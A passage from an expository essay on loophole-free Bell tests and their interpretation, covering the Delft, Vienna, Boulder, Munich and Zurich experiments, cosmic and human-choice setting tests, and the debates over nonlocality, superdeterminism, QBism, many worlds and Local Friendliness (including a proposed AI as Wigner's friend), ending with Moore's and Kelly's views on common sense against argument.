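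The detection loophole could have reopened if information about the settings had reached the middle laboratory in time to affect which pairs it accepted. The group therefore timed the random choices so that no signal from them could arrive there before the photons did. The group also had to finish both measurements before light could cross between the stations, which takes 4.27 microseconds. Choosing a setting and preparing the measurement took at most 0.48 microseconds and reading the spin took 3.7, which left 0.09 microseconds to spare.

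Before the test, the group measured the quality of their entangled pairs and predicted S = 2.30 ± 0.07. They also fixed the measurement angles and the rule for accepting photons at the middle station. In 220 hours they completed 245 trials and found S = 2.42 ± 0.20.

### The Delft data as a game

The electron measurements met the winning condition of the CHSH game in 196 of the 245 rounds, or exactly 80%. Since the win rate is 1/2 + S/8, this gives S = 2.40. The published value of 2.42 differs slightly because the four combinations of settings did not come up equally often. The best strategy without entanglement would win about 184 rounds on average, and an ideal quantum strategy about 209.

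The group measured the strength of this evidence with a P value, which is the highest probability, under any local theory, of a result at least as good as the one observed. It is not the probability that local realism is true. Under the usual assumptions that the trials are independent and the errors follow a bell curve, they got 0.019. They then dropped those assumptions, allowed for slightly imperfect random numbers, and got 0.039.

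The larger figure allows for memory. Suppose the team remembers every earlier question and answer, and uses them to choose its plan for round 200. Any plan still fails for at least one of the four combinations of questions, and the generators pick the next combination afresh, so the team's chance of winning the round is at most 75%, whatever has happened so far. Memory therefore cannot raise the chance of 196 or more wins in 245 rounds above about 3.9%, which is the chance for a team that wins each round independently with probability 3/4.

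That is weak evidence by the standards of physics, and the group was a little lucky to get it. They had predicted S = 2.30, which corresponds to about 193 wins and, by the same calculation, a P value of about 10%. A few months later they added 300 trials. For the two runs together, Kaiser gives S = 2.38 ± 0.14, which is 2.7 standard deviations above the limit.

### Photons in Vienna and Boulder

Two other groups closed the same loopholes with photons before the end of 2015. Both used weakly entangled pairs and a version of Eberhard's inequality.

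In *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons* (2015), Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues report an experiment in the sub-basement of Vienna's Hofburg palace, with stations 58 metres apart. Including all losses between the source and the recorded click, they detected 78.6% of the photons on one side and 76.2% on the other. Their laser fired a million pulses a second for 3,510 seconds, giving about 3.5 billion trials, each with new settings. Most pulses produced no photon pair, so the two sides of the inequality differed by only 7.27 × 10⁻⁶ per trial. Over the whole run, this gave a P value of at most 3.74 × 10⁻³¹, even allowing for the possibility that earlier trials influenced later ones.

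Giustina and colleagues point out that with a P value as small as 10⁻³¹, any remaining doubt comes from other sources, such as human error or a fault in the apparatus. The P value does not account for such errors, for example a wrongly measured cable length.

Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues (2015), in *A strong loophole-free test of local realism*, put their stations in Boulder about 185 metres apart and detected 74.7% and 75.6% of the photons. Stray light and heat radiation sometimes caused false clicks, which narrowed their margin by raising the efficiency they needed from 66.7% to 72.5%.

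Shalm and colleagues considered only trials that gave one of the four results in Eberhard's inequality, and before analysing the data they fixed how many of these to count, 12,127 in the main analysis. If the settings are equally likely, local realism allows each of these trials at most a 50% chance of giving the result on the left of the inequality. That result occurred 6,378 times. A fair coin tossed 12,127 times would land heads at least that often with a probability of about six in a billion (P = 5.9 × 10⁻⁹). When they supposed that a local theory could guess each setting correctly 50.15% of the time instead of 50%, the P value rose to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷.

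That figure is the smallest of four they calculated for different groupings of laser pulses, and it comes from the last of six runs, when the equipment was most stable. Choosing the best of several results makes a P value look better than it is, but this one stays below one in 100,000 even when multiplied by 24 to account for four groupings in each of six runs.

Delft had by far the longest distance between measurements, recorded a result in every trial, and found a value of S well above the limit, but it ran few trials. Vienna had very strong statistical evidence, but its timing left only about 4 nanoseconds to spare between a choice of setting and the end of the distant measurement. Boulder had about 38 nanoseconds to spare in its main analysis. Someone who suspects that a timing error explains Vienna's result, or that chance explains Delft's, needs a different explanation for Boulder's.

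### Munich and Zurich

In 2017, Wenjamin Rosenfeld, Harald Weinfurter and colleagues in Munich published an event-ready test using single atoms 398 metres apart. They collected far more pairs than the Delft experiment had and measured S = 2.221 ± 0.033. *Analysis of assumptions in BIG Bell Test experiments* (2019) lists the P value as about 10⁻⁹.

In 2023 Simon Storz, Andreas Wallraff and colleagues at ETH Zurich published a test with superconducting circuits, which are electrical devices large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. They connected two circuits through a 30-metre tube cooled to near absolute zero and could entangle them on demand, without waiting for a chance detection. They had to choose the settings and finish reading the circuits within a tenth of a microsecond, the time light takes to travel 30 metres. They found S = 2.0747 ± 0.0033, which is only slightly above the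 limit of 2, but the uncertainty was small because they ran more than a million trials.

| Test | Entangled systems | Distance | Trials | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft, 2015 | electrons in diamond | 1,280 m | 245 | 0.039 |
| Vienna, 2015 | photons | 58 m | about 3.5 billion | 3.74 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Boulder, 2015 | photons | 185 m | about 177 million | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Munich, 2017 | atoms | 398 m | about 10,000 | about 10⁻⁹ |
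| Zurich, 2023 | superconducting circuits | 30 m | over 1 million | below 10⁻¹⁰⁸ |

The strength of the evidence for a violation does not depend only on the violation's size. Of the three experiments that measured S, Zurich had the lowest value and the strongest evidence, while Delft had the highest value and the weakest evidence. The variety of systems also matters, because a flaw peculiar to photon detectors could not explain the results from electrons in diamond.

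### Starlight, quasars and 100,000 volunteers

All the 2015 tests relied on random number generators close to the apparatus, so an unknown cause could have influenced both the generators and the particles a few microseconds before each trial. Shalm and colleagues made this less plausible by combining the output of their generators with digits of π and bits from films and television programmes, including *Back to the Future*, so that predicting a setting required knowing every input.

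Other groups used starlight to choose the settings. In *Cosmic Bell Test*, Handsteiner, Friedman and colleagues (2016) pointed small telescopes in Vienna at two Milky Way stars, one for each station. Each station used one setting if the star's photon had a wavelength longer than about 700 nanometres and the other if it was shorter. They assumed that each photon had kept its colour since leaving the star. In two three-minute runs with different pairs of stars, they found S = 2.43 and S = 2.50. Any common cause would have had to act about 600 years ago or earlier, before the light left the nearer star in each pair.

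Two years later much the same team used quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies, and two large telescopes on the island of La Palma. Rauch, Handsteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars*, found S = 2.65 with light that had left one quasar 7.78 billion years ago and the other 12.21 billion years ago. A second pair of quasars gave 2.63. (Sarubi and colleagues credit the quasar test to Handsteiner's 2017 publication, but that experiment used the stars.)

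For the first pair of quasars, a common cause would have had to lie in the past of at least one of them. This excludes 96% of the region of space and time from which anything could have influenced the experiment, whereas the test with stars had excluded only about 0.00001%. Even so, someone willing to believe that a common cause fixed the results 600 years ago may not find it much harder to believe that one did so 8 billion years ago.

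Both cosmic tests sent their entangled photons through open air and lost too many to close the detection loophole. A group in Shanghai led by Jian-Wei Pan closed both that loophole and the locality loophole in *Testing Local Realism into the Past without Detection and Locality Loopholes* (2018). They kept each station about 90 metres from the source, which left so little time that they needed starlight at a high rate, and only bright, nearby stars provide it. Because the stars were nearby, the test could rule out common causes only from about the previous 11 years. Its P value was 7.87 × 10⁻⁴.

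Bell had once suggested letting people choose the measurement settings. On 30 November 2016 an international collaboration did so with about 100,000 volunteers, who typed zeros and ones into an online game. Players scored better when a program failed to predict their next entry. Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging local realism with human choices*, report that the volunteers made 97,347,490 choices, which determined settings for 13 experiments in 12 laboratories on five continents. The experiments strongly contradicted local realism.

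People are poor random number generators. The volunteers typed 0 about 52% of the time and switched digits too often, about 64% of the time. Bell's theorem allows such patterns as long as the settings are independent of λ. Patterns become a problem when they let a distant station predict the next setting from earlier ones. The volunteers' choices also had time to reach every station, because light could cross the Earth many times while a person decided on a key. *Analysis of assumptions in BIG Bell Test experiments* therefore says that the locality loophole stayed open in the strict sense, and that one has to trust that neither side had access to the other's choices.

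Abellán and colleagues conclude that if human will is free, some physical events are impossible to predict. Someone who thinks brains obey the same local laws as everything else will not accept that premise, and may prefer the tests that used light from quasars to choose the measurement settings.

### What no Bell test can exclude

Physicists call the 2015 experiments "loophole-free", but they do not mean that these experiments assume nothing. Shalm and colleagues list three assumptions that no Bell test can do without:

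- The measurements of times and places are reliable.
- The outcomes are final once the equipment has recorded them.
- The random number generators are independent of each other and of the particles.

Better surveying can support the first of these, but no experiment can fully establish the other two. Any two events on Earth have a shared past, so a common cause at or near the Big Bang always remains possible. Superdeterminism is the idea that such a cause arranged every choice of setting. Experimenters also cannot prove when a random bit came into existence. Hensen and colleagues could show only that their result holds if the bits existed up to 690 nanoseconds before the equipment recorded them.

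### When is a measurement finished?

The assumption that recorded outcomes are final leaves the collapse-locality loophole. In some versions of quantum mechanics, a measurement makes the spread-out quantum state collapse to a single result through a physical process that takes time. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that if collapse is slow enough, the result at one station may still be undecided when a signal arrives from the other. The timing in the Delft, Vienna and Boulder experiments would then refer to the wrong moment.

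One remedy is to move the stations so far apart that even a slow collapse finishes before light could travel between them. An earlier experiment placed them 18 kilometres apart to test a theory in which gravity causes the collapse. At a laboratory in Argentina, Agüero, Bourdieu and colleagues (*Test of the essential collapse-locality loophole*, 2026) instead compared the recorded arrival times of entangled photons with those of ordinary electrical pulses, which do not have to wait for a collapse. With the stations 1 metre apart, they concluded that collapse took at most 8.5 nanoseconds. They then moved the stations 24 metres apart, a distance light crosses in 80 nanoseconds. If each result had to wait for a signal from the other station, the clicks should have come about 72 nanoseconds later. They shifted by no more than about 1.5 nanoseconds, and S was 2.73 ± 0.07.

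This closes only the weaker form of the loophole, in which the outcome at one station influences the other. The settings changed mechanically, once every 30 seconds, so information about them could have reached both stations long before the photons arrived. The experimenters also discarded photons without a detected partner, so they had to assume fair sampling.

Agüero and colleagues assume that a slow collapse would make the equipment record a later time. A supporter of the loophole can reply that the clock and the computer memory are also physical systems that must collapse, and that once they did, the record would show the ordinary arrival time. On that view, the timing data are weak evidence of when the outcome became definite, and only a much greater distance between the stations would help.

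### Entangled Z bosons

Physicists have also looked for entanglement at far higher energies. CERN's *Strong evidence for quantum entanglement between Z bosons*, published in September 2026, reports results from ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Both had already observed entanglement between top quarks. In the new work, they studied Higgs bosons that decay into two Z bosons, the particles that carry part of the weak nuclear force. A Higgs boson has no spin, so the spins of the two Z bosons must cancel. The Z bosons decay almost immediately into electrons or muons, and the physicists used these particles to reconstruct the Z bosons' spins.

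This is evidence of entanglement but not a loophole-free Bell test, mainly because nobody chooses a setting. Bell's limit comes from requiring λ to fix a result for every setting an experimenter might choose. Here, the detector only records the directions in which the Z bosons' decay products travel. A local theory can account for any such data by assuming that the directions were fixed when the Higgs boson decayed. In the game, this is like letting the players write both the questions and the answers beforehand.

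The physicists also rely on the quantum theory of Z boson decay to infer spins from those directions. The gamma-ray experiments of the 1970s had the same weakness. Entanglement is also a weaker claim than a Bell violation, because some entangled states satisfy every Bell inequality for ordinary measurements on single pairs. ATLAS and CMS were testing whether entanglement appears where quantum mechanics predicts it, in particles too heavy and short-lived to study on an optical bench.

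## Reading the result: which assumption has to go

The experiments completed since 2015 rule out every theory that meets all of Bell's conditions. They don't show which condition fails, and the physicists who did them disagree about it.

Aspect, Clauser and Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for their Bell tests. *Test of the physical significance of Bell nonlocality* (Vieira, Ramanathan and Cabello, 2024) collects the three laureates' comments on what the result means. Aspect said that when we do something to the first system, "it instantaneously reacts on the other one". Clauser said he was "still totally confused about what's going on". Zeilinger said he hoped to be alive when someone finds the answer.

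In 2025 the journal Nature asked physicists which interpretation of quantum mechanics they favoured, and more than 1,100 replied. The Copenhagen interpretation, a loose tradition that goes back to Bohr, came first with 36%. Approaches that treat the quantum state as information got 17%, many worlds 15% and Bohm's theory 7%. Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite was correct. These interpretations give up different premises of Bell's, though the survey had no direct question about them.

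### Attempts to fault the theorem

A few physicists think no assumption has to go, because Bell's conditions were too narrow. Santos (2025), in *Are Bell's conditions for local realism general enough?*, accepts the data but argues that a local theory may violate the inequality. Bell treated detection as a yes or no, whereas a real detector absorbs energy over some nanoseconds and may fire more than once. Santos describes a model with ordinary fluctuating light, splits each time window in half, and calculates that joint detections can be frequent enough to violate a Bell inequality.

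But Bell allowed λ to be a set of functions, so it can include the whole history of a light wave. If experimenters record only whether each detector fired during the window, there are two outcomes on each side, and the proof applies however the detector works. Santos's calculation must therefore contain a mistake. He treats the four ways of getting a joint click as independent, although some of them require the same click from Alice. If Alice's and Bob's clicks always occur together, with probability 1/2 in each half of the window, Alice clicks at least once with probability 3/4. Santos's formula gives a joint click a probability of 0.86, which is impossible because every joint click includes a click from Alice.

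Marian Kupczynski argued in 2020 that Bell had left out variables that belong to the measuring instruments and may change with the setting. In a 2023 reply, cited in *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof* (Gill, Helland and Jongejan, 2026), Gill and a colleague derived the CHSH inequality with those variables included. Bell had not excluded them, because λ can list the state each instrument would be in at each of its settings.

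Bart Jongejan, one of the three authors, nevertheless proposes a hidden-variable model that exceeds the limit. In his model, the angle between the two instruments emerges from many trials rather than being an input. In the CHSH game, however, the referee supplies the questions. Two unconnected computers that share data beforehand and answer separately cannot win more than 75% of the rounds on average, whatever program they run. Jongejan's model does not show how they could do better, because it needs the angle to emerge from the results.

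Others have proposed changing the rules of probability. Chen (2020) answers in *Bell's Theorem, Quantum Probabilities, and Superdeterminism* that the proof needs only proportions. If every pair of photons has one property from a fixed list, the numbers of pairs with each property must add up to the total, whatever probability turns out to be.

A later example by Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Zeilinger does not even need proportions. Three experimenters each measure one of three entangled particles in one of two ways, X or Y, and get +1 or −1. For a suitable state, quantum mechanics predicts that the product of their results is always +1 when exactly one of them measures X, and always −1 when all three do. Suppose that the particles carried fixed results. Then

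(X₁Y₂Y₃)(Y₁X₂Y₃)(Y₁Y₂X₃) = X₁X₂X₃,

because each Y appears twice and its square is 1. The left side is +1, so the right side must be +1 as well, but quantum mechanics predicts −1. A single run with ideal equipment could show the conflict.

### Two theorems and a disputed phrase

The phrase "local realism" suggests that physicists have to choose between locality and realism. Wiseman thinks this is only one way to present the result, because there are two theorems. As he reads it, the 1964 theorem excludes the combination of determinism and locality, in the narrow sense that concerns only the distant setting, so physicists can choose which of the two to give up. The 1976 theorem leaves no such choice because it excludes a single condition, local causality, which factorizability expresses.

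Wiseman divides the physicists who take sides into operationalists and realists. Operationalists care about what experimenters can do and predict. They prefer the 1964 theorem because ordinary quantum mechanics already satisfies its locality condition, and they give up determinism. Realists hold that correlations need explaining and that a fundamental theory should not mention experimenters or their choices. They prefer the 1976 theorem, as Bell did. When others suggested that relativity required only a ban on faster-than-light signals, Bell asked who "we" were and why our ability to signal should matter to physics.

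Relativity alone implies neither condition. Operationalists also need the principle that if an event depends statistically on a free choice, the choice is one of its causes. Realists need the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's stronger principle that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, a common cause accounts for the correlation. Wiseman and Cavalcanti (2015), in *Causarum Investigatio and the Two Bell's Theorems of John Bell*, argue that the dispute between the camps therefore comes from their different views of causation.

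The word "realism" makes the dispute harder to follow. Bell never used it to name a premise of his theorem. In this debate it usually means that something fixes the results in advance, whereas philosophers normally use it for the belief that things exist independently of minds. Someone can believe that atoms exist whether or not anyone looks and that they decay at random. Physicists who say that Bell tests refute realism often mean only that nothing fixes the results in advance.

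*Are there really two different Bell's theorems?* (2015) sides with Bell against Wiseman's reading of the 1964 paper, but both sides agree on the mathematics. Wiseman considers the 1976 theorem more important because its single premise is weaker than the two premises of 1964 combined.

### Nonlocality

Maudlin (2014), in *What Bell Did*, argues that the experiments refute locality and that no other assumption could be given up instead. His argument combines Einstein's reasoning with Bell's. If nothing fixes the results in advance, the outcome at one end is a matter of chance, and the other particle could not reliably match it without some influence between the two, which locality rules out. If something does fix them in advance, a local theory must satisfy Bell's inequality, which experiments violate.

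Maudlin illustrates the first half with Bertlmann's socks. Suppose a sock has no colour until someone looks at it, and the sock then takes one on at random. That would be odd, but it would involve no action at a distance. Now suppose two such socks always turn out to have different colours, however far apart they are. Looking at one must then affect which colour the other can take on. These socks are nonlocal because they lack the predetermined colours that keep ordinary socks local.

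Maudlin challenges anyone who blames realism to say where the proof assumes it. The proof does not assume it in the symbol λ, since λ can stand for anything at all. The challenge is fair, and most people who recommend giving up realism do not answer it. But Maudlin goes too far when he says that Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's criterion of reality is true by the meaning of its words. Fine's example of the woman who becomes an aunt shows how a new fact about something might come into being without anyone disturbing it.

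Much of Maudlin's disagreement with Wiseman concerns what counts as an influence. Maudlin's locality covers everything about Alice's experiment, including its result, not only her choice of setting. An operationalist can say that nobody controls the result, so nobody has influenced anything. Maudlin can reply that this lack of control does not explain why the results match.

Bohm's theory is one example of accepting nonlocality. It describes measurement as an ordinary physical process, but its usual form requires a fact about what is happening "now" at distant places. Relativity includes no such fact, and if Bohm's theory is right, no experiment could reveal it.

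Not every nonlocal theory has the drawback of adding structure to space and time. In 2006 Roderich Tumulka published a relativistic version of a theory in which wave functions collapse at random, and it needs no such structure. Even so, a nonlocal influence would be unlike any in earlier physics. Gravity weakens with distance and takes time to arrive, whereas quantum mechanics predicts the same correlations at any distance.

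### Why nonlocality sends no signals

Maudlin does not claim that signals can pass instantaneously from Bob to Alice, although Gill and colleagues write that authors such as him seem to claim this. The socks in his example cannot carry a message, because nobody can control which colour appears.

The same is true of entangled photons. Suppose that Alice's and Bob's polarisers differ by an angle θ. Half the time Alice gets +1, and Bob then gets +1 with probability cos²θ. The other half of the time she gets −1, and he gets +1 with probability sin²θ. Altogether, Bob's chance of +1 is

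½cos²θ + ½sin²θ = ½,

whatever angle Alice picks. The correlation appears only when they compare their records, and they need an ordinary message to do that. If Alice could force her photon to give +1, Bob's odds would depend on her angle and she could signal to him.

In Bohm's theory, turning Alice's polariser can change the result for one of Bob's photons. But if the starting positions are spread according to |ψ|², as many results change from +1 to −1 as change the other way, so Bob's totals stay the same. Someone who knew the positions more precisely than quantum mechanics allows could use the effect to signal.

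Critics find it suspicious that Bohm's theory contains influences everywhere that always cancel exactly. A slightly different spread of positions would make them detectable. Bohm's supporters can answer that the |ψ|² spread is a kind of equilibrium, like the even temperature of a room.

### Giving up predetermined or shared outcomes

Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang report in their widely used textbook that most physicists would drop "realism", the assumption that measurements reveal results that were already there. Dropping it requires no new theory, since ordinary quantum mechanics never included predetermined results, and it keeps the rule that Alice's choices make no difference to Bob's odds.

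A Bell violation can also be used to certify that random numbers are unpredictable, even to the manufacturer of the device. Suppose an eavesdropper knew enough about λ to predict every result in a Bell test. To account for the violation, some of her predictions for Bob would have to depend on Alice's setting, so if she told Bob what she knew, he could learn that setting at once. If faster-than-light signals are impossible in principle, nobody can have such knowledge.

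The drawback is that the correlations then have no explanation of the usual kind. The statistician Inge Helland, one of Gill's co-authors, accepts this. He keeps locality and denies that measurements nobody made would have had definite results. In his account, quantum mechanics describes what an observer, or a group of observers who communicate, can know, and there is a limit to what any observer can know at once. Gill also denies that such measurements would have had definite results, but he regards the randomness itself as nonlocal and thinks the choice between locality and realism is a false one.

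QBism, which the physicist Christopher Fuchs and others developed, goes further. QBists regard a quantum state as one person's expectations, and a measurement outcome as that person's own experience. Nobody experiences Alice's and Bob's distant results together. Alice learns Bob's result only when his message reaches her, no faster than light, so on this view there is no correlation between distant events to explain.

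QBism makes quantum mechanics local, but it gives up the premise that each measurement has one outcome that is the same for everyone. Wiseman summarises the position as "L'état quantique, c'est moi." QBists accept that other people exist, but they have to deny that the two laboratory notebooks record facts about a single shared world in the way Bell assumed. The whole case against local realism came from comparing such notebooks.

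### Many worlds

In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible outcome occurs. Measuring a photon leaves one version of Alice who saw +1 and another who saw −1, and the same happens to Bob. Supporters say each change takes place locally. When Alice's and Bob's messages meet, the versions of Alice and Bob match up in the proportions that quantum mechanics gives, and no influence has to travel between them beforehand.

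Maudlin agrees that Bell's theorem doesn't apply to many worlds, because there are no single results to correlate. But he points out that this doesn't show that many worlds is local, only that Bell's argument can't prove it nonlocal. Brown and Timpson defend a version in which nothing acts at a distance, although the states of the entangled pair's parts still don't determine the pair's joint state.

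The many-worlds interpretation keeps the equations of quantum mechanics and adds nothing to them, but it has difficulty explaining probabilities. A team with entangled photons wins 85.4% of rounds in the CHSH game, yet in many-worlds it both wins and loses every round, and some versions of the players lose nearly all of them. Supporters therefore give each branch a weight and argue that people should expect to find themselves in branches with high weight. The main dispute about the theory is whether they can justify that rule or have to add it as an extra assumption.

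### Superdeterminism and influences from the future

A local theory can also survive by rejecting measurement independence, as superdeterminism does. Hossenfelder and Palmer (2020), in *Rethinking Superdeterminism*, defend this option because they want a local, deterministic theory that explains what happens in a measurement, and Bell's theorem otherwise rules one out.

The usual objection to superdeterminism, which Shimony, Horne and Clauser made in 1976, is that it would make all experiments worthless. Maudlin compares superdeterminists to a tobacco company that dismisses a controlled trial on mice by blaming the coin tosses that assigned the mice to groups.

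Hossenfelder and Palmer answer that measurement independence concerns what would have happened if the same particles had been measured with different settings, which nobody can observe. Researchers running a drug trial can compare a group tested in January with one tested in February, and a superdeterministic theory need not predict any strange difference between them. The theory may just rule out some combinations of particles and settings, much as a law of nature forbids two electrons from being in the same state. They add that a principle that holds for mice may not hold for photons.

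Chen replies that scientists do not discover measurement independence by experiment, because they have to assume it to learn anything from experiments. He accepts that it could fail for photons and hold for mice, but nobody has shown how a superdeterministic theory would produce that difference. Random number generators and experimenters are also large objects, like mice, and the correlation must extend to them for the theory to work.

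Chen's own objection is that a superdeterministic theory would have to be very complicated. If paired photons always agree at equal angles, and 25% of pairs disagree when the polarisers are 30° apart, then a local theory with independent settings allows at most 50% to disagree at 60°. Quantum mechanics predicts 75%. A superdeterministic theory can match that figure if the 60° measurements receive a different mixture of pairs. But this has to happen whether the experimenter chooses the settings from the digits of π, rolls of dice or the letters in Act V of *Hamlet*. Chen doubts that any simple condition on the early universe could arrange all of this, and he thinks we should give complicated theories less credence from the start.

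Physicists do accept some conditions on the early universe. For instance, they explain why heat flows from hot things to cold ones by assuming that the universe began with very low entropy. But that condition can be stated with a few quantities, such as density and pressure.

A 2020 model by Ciepielewski, Okon and Sudarsky complicates Chen's argument. They place a complete copy of the universe at every point in space, let each copy follow Bohm's theory, and start all the copies in the same state. Each point then behaves according to its own copy, so nothing has to travel between points. The laws and the initial condition are simple. Chen responds that the complexity has moved into the contents of the world, which now include infinitely many extra universes. That seems right, but it differs from his original objection.

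In *On tardigrades, superdeterminism, and the struggle for sanity*, Aaronson asks why a theory that allows such correlations would produce only the ones quantum mechanics predicts, and not also telepathy. Hossenfelder replied under his post that experimenters can choose any settings, and that how the prepared state evolves depends on their choice. Aaronson answered that if each particle's state depends only on the nearby setting, Bell's limit still applies, and if it depends on the distant one, the theory is nonlocal. A superdeterminist can avoid both outcomes only if the correlation was in place beforehand, which again raises the question of initial conditions.

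Hossenfelder and Palmer propose a test. If hidden details of the detector determine the results, repeated measurements from nearly identical starting conditions should give similar results instead of random ones. They cannot yet say how similar the conditions would have to be, so a failure to find the pattern would not refute the idea. Bell said that if someone produced a theory in which such correlations were inevitable, he would "not refuse to listen". So far nobody has produced one that is simpler than its nonlocal rivals.

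In a related proposal, the settings influence λ from the future. The influence would run back along a photon's path to the source and then out along its partner's path, so it would never cross the gap directly. Ken Wharton and Nathan Argaman have surveyed such models, which give up the premise that causes come before effects. Anyone who proposes one has to explain why nobody can use the influence to send messages into the past. Hossenfelder and Palmer dislike the term "retrocausality" because, in their view, such a model only uses information about a later measurement as an input, and nothing travels backwards in time.

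Part of the appeal of all these theories is that a small failure of Bell's premises is often enough to reproduce the data. Vieira and colleagues show that this is not true in general. They consider two experimenters who each choose between two measurements with 2ᴺ possible results. Suppose that no λ completely rules out any combination of settings, and that the distant setting can shift the odds of a result by at most ε, where 0 means no effect and 1 means complete control. One particular probability can then be no larger than

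2ε − ε².

Quantum mechanics predicts that this probability is 0.09 when N = 1 and 0.61 when N = 10, and that it approaches 1 as N grows. An ideal experiment with N = 10 would therefore exclude every such theory with ε below about 0.38. With large enough N, the only hidden-variable theories left would be those in which one of the two premises fails completely, such as Bohm's theory and full superdeterminism. Quantum mechanics without hidden variables would also survive.

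### Local Friendliness

Another way to narrow the options is to prove a theorem from weaker premises. In the 1960s the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory and sees one result. Wigner, outside, can describe the laboratory and everyone in it by a quantum state that contains both possible results. In principle, he could reverse everything that happened inside.

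Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues combined this story with a Bell test in *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* (2019). Their three assumptions, jointly called Local Friendliness, are that an observed event is a fact for everybody, that a distant setting does not affect the odds of a result, and that the settings are independent of whatever else is relevant.

In a simple version, two friends in separate sealed laboratories each measure one photon of an entangled pair and get results A and B. Alice is outside the first laboratory and Bob is outside the second. Each either asks the friend inside for the result, or reverses the friend's measurement and measures the photon at another angle. The results of these new measurements are A′ and B′.

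In a round where both of them reverse, all four results have occurred, although no record of A and B remains. So

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′

is +2 or −2, just as in the proof of the CHSH inequality. The other two assumptions guarantee that the results have the same statistics in rounds where Alice or Bob asks the friend instead. S can therefore be at most 2. Quantum mechanics predicts up to 2.83, because reversing a friend's measurement restores the entangled state.

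This argument does not assume that anything fixed the results before the friends looked, or that correlations have common causes. Giving up determinism, which is one response to Bell's theorem, is therefore not enough here. Bohm's theory gives up locality, as before. In QBism and many worlds, the friend's result is not a fact for everybody. Wigner concluded that quantum states collapse before they come to include an observer. If so, nobody could reverse the friend's measurement, and S would stay within the limit. An experiment could test whether he was right.

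A suitable friend is hard to find because nobody can reverse a human observer's measurement. In the first experiments the friend was a single photon, which few people would call an observer. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024) reports violations on small quantum computers, with loopholes still open, and proposes tests with progressively larger friends.

Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Eleanor Rieffel, a quantum computing researcher at NASA, have proposed using an AI system as the friend. A quantum computer would run a human-level AI that observes a result and has a thought about it, and the experimenters would then reverse the computation. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) sets out their theorem, which shows that six assumptions cannot all be true:

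- A free intervention has no effect on distant events that light from it cannot reach.
- Thoughts depend on physical processes that happen in a particular place.
- My own communicable thoughts are absolutely real.
- If someone else shows cognitive ability at least equal to mine, the thoughts they communicate are as real as mine.
- A digital computer can run a human-level AI.
- Very large and very fast quantum computers are physically possible.

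According to a NASA report, *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), the full experiment would require the two sides to be at least as far apart as the Earth and the Moon. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to travel that distance, so the AI would have to have its thought and the experimenters would have to finish their measurements within that time. The report states that the necessary AI and quantum computer could be feasible within the next few decades.

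Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, points out that the proposal's proof needs a further assumption, that the number of thinking agents does not vary between phases of the experiment. Running, reversing and measuring an AI might create or remove agents, and Kent argues that this could happen naturally even in versions of quantum theory with only one world.

He also questions using cognitive ability to decide whether an observation counts. The reasons for treating my own thoughts as absolutely real seem to depend on my being conscious, and an AI could match human abilities without being conscious. Someone who wanted to keep the other assumptions after a violation could then say that the AI had never observed anything. To close that loophole, the experimenters would need a way to tell whether the AI was conscious, which an experiment on photons cannot provide.

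## When common sense should give way to an argument or a test

Einstein defended local realism for almost thirty years, and it is false unless superdeterminism or something like it is right. That does not by itself make him unreasonable, because people can reason well from the evidence they have and still be wrong.

### Moore's pencil

The English philosopher G. E. Moore gave the classic defence of keeping a conviction despite an argument against it. In lectures in 1910 and 1911, he considered two of David Hume's principles, which implied that Moore could not know that the pencil in his hand existed. Moore answered that he did know it, so at least one of the principles must be false. He was more certain about the pencil than about the principles. Philosophers call it a Moorean response to reject a premise because its denial is more credible than the argument's conclusion.

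The argument of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen has the same form:

- If the quantum description is complete, what is real about particle 2 depends on what someone does to particle 1.
- It does not depend on that.
- So the quantum description is not complete.

For the second step, they offered little more than the remark that "no reasonable definition of reality" could permit the alternative. Einstein was firmer in 1949. Bell quotes him as writing that we should "absolutely hold fast" to the supposition that the real situation of one system is independent of what is done to a distant one.

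Einstein's response required giving up less than most Moorean responses do. He kept every prediction of quantum mechanics and rejected only the claim that the theory's description was complete, so physicists could agree with him without abandoning any result.

With its missing assumptions added, the argument is valid, but validity does not settle whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. A physicist who was certain that quantum mechanics is complete could start from the same first step and conclude that locality fails. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false. If Bohm's theory is right, Einstein was wrong about locality but right that the wave function leaves something out.

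In 1935 it was reasonable to trust locality more than completeness. The success of the field theories supported locality, no experiment counted against it, and even Bohr did not openly reject it. Einstein's word "absolutely" in his 1949 sentence is harder to defend. In his 1948 essay he had said only that he knew of no fact that made it likely physicists would have to give up the principle, which suggests that some fact could have changed his mind. But if he meant the 1949 sentence literally, no experiment could have changed it.

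### Can an argument do it alone?

The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1973 that we come to philosophy with a stock of opinions, and that it is not philosophy's business to undermine or justify them to any great extent. Kelly (2008) defends a similar view in *Common Sense as Evidence*. He asks whether a philosophical argument could make it rational for people to give up their ordinary beliefs, not whether they would in fact do so.

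Suppose a philosopher derives the conclusion that there are no tables from premises we accept. We learn that we must give up either a premise or our belief in tables, but not which one. Kelly thinks science can resolve this kind of conflict in a way that philosophy can't. A theory that seems almost certainly false may predict something nobody expects to see. If people then see it, they have reason to take the theory seriously, and they can check the observation even if they doubt the theory. Nothing similar could happen to Peter van Inwagen's theory that there are no chairs, since, as Kelly notes, an unexpected shortage of places to sit would not confirm it.

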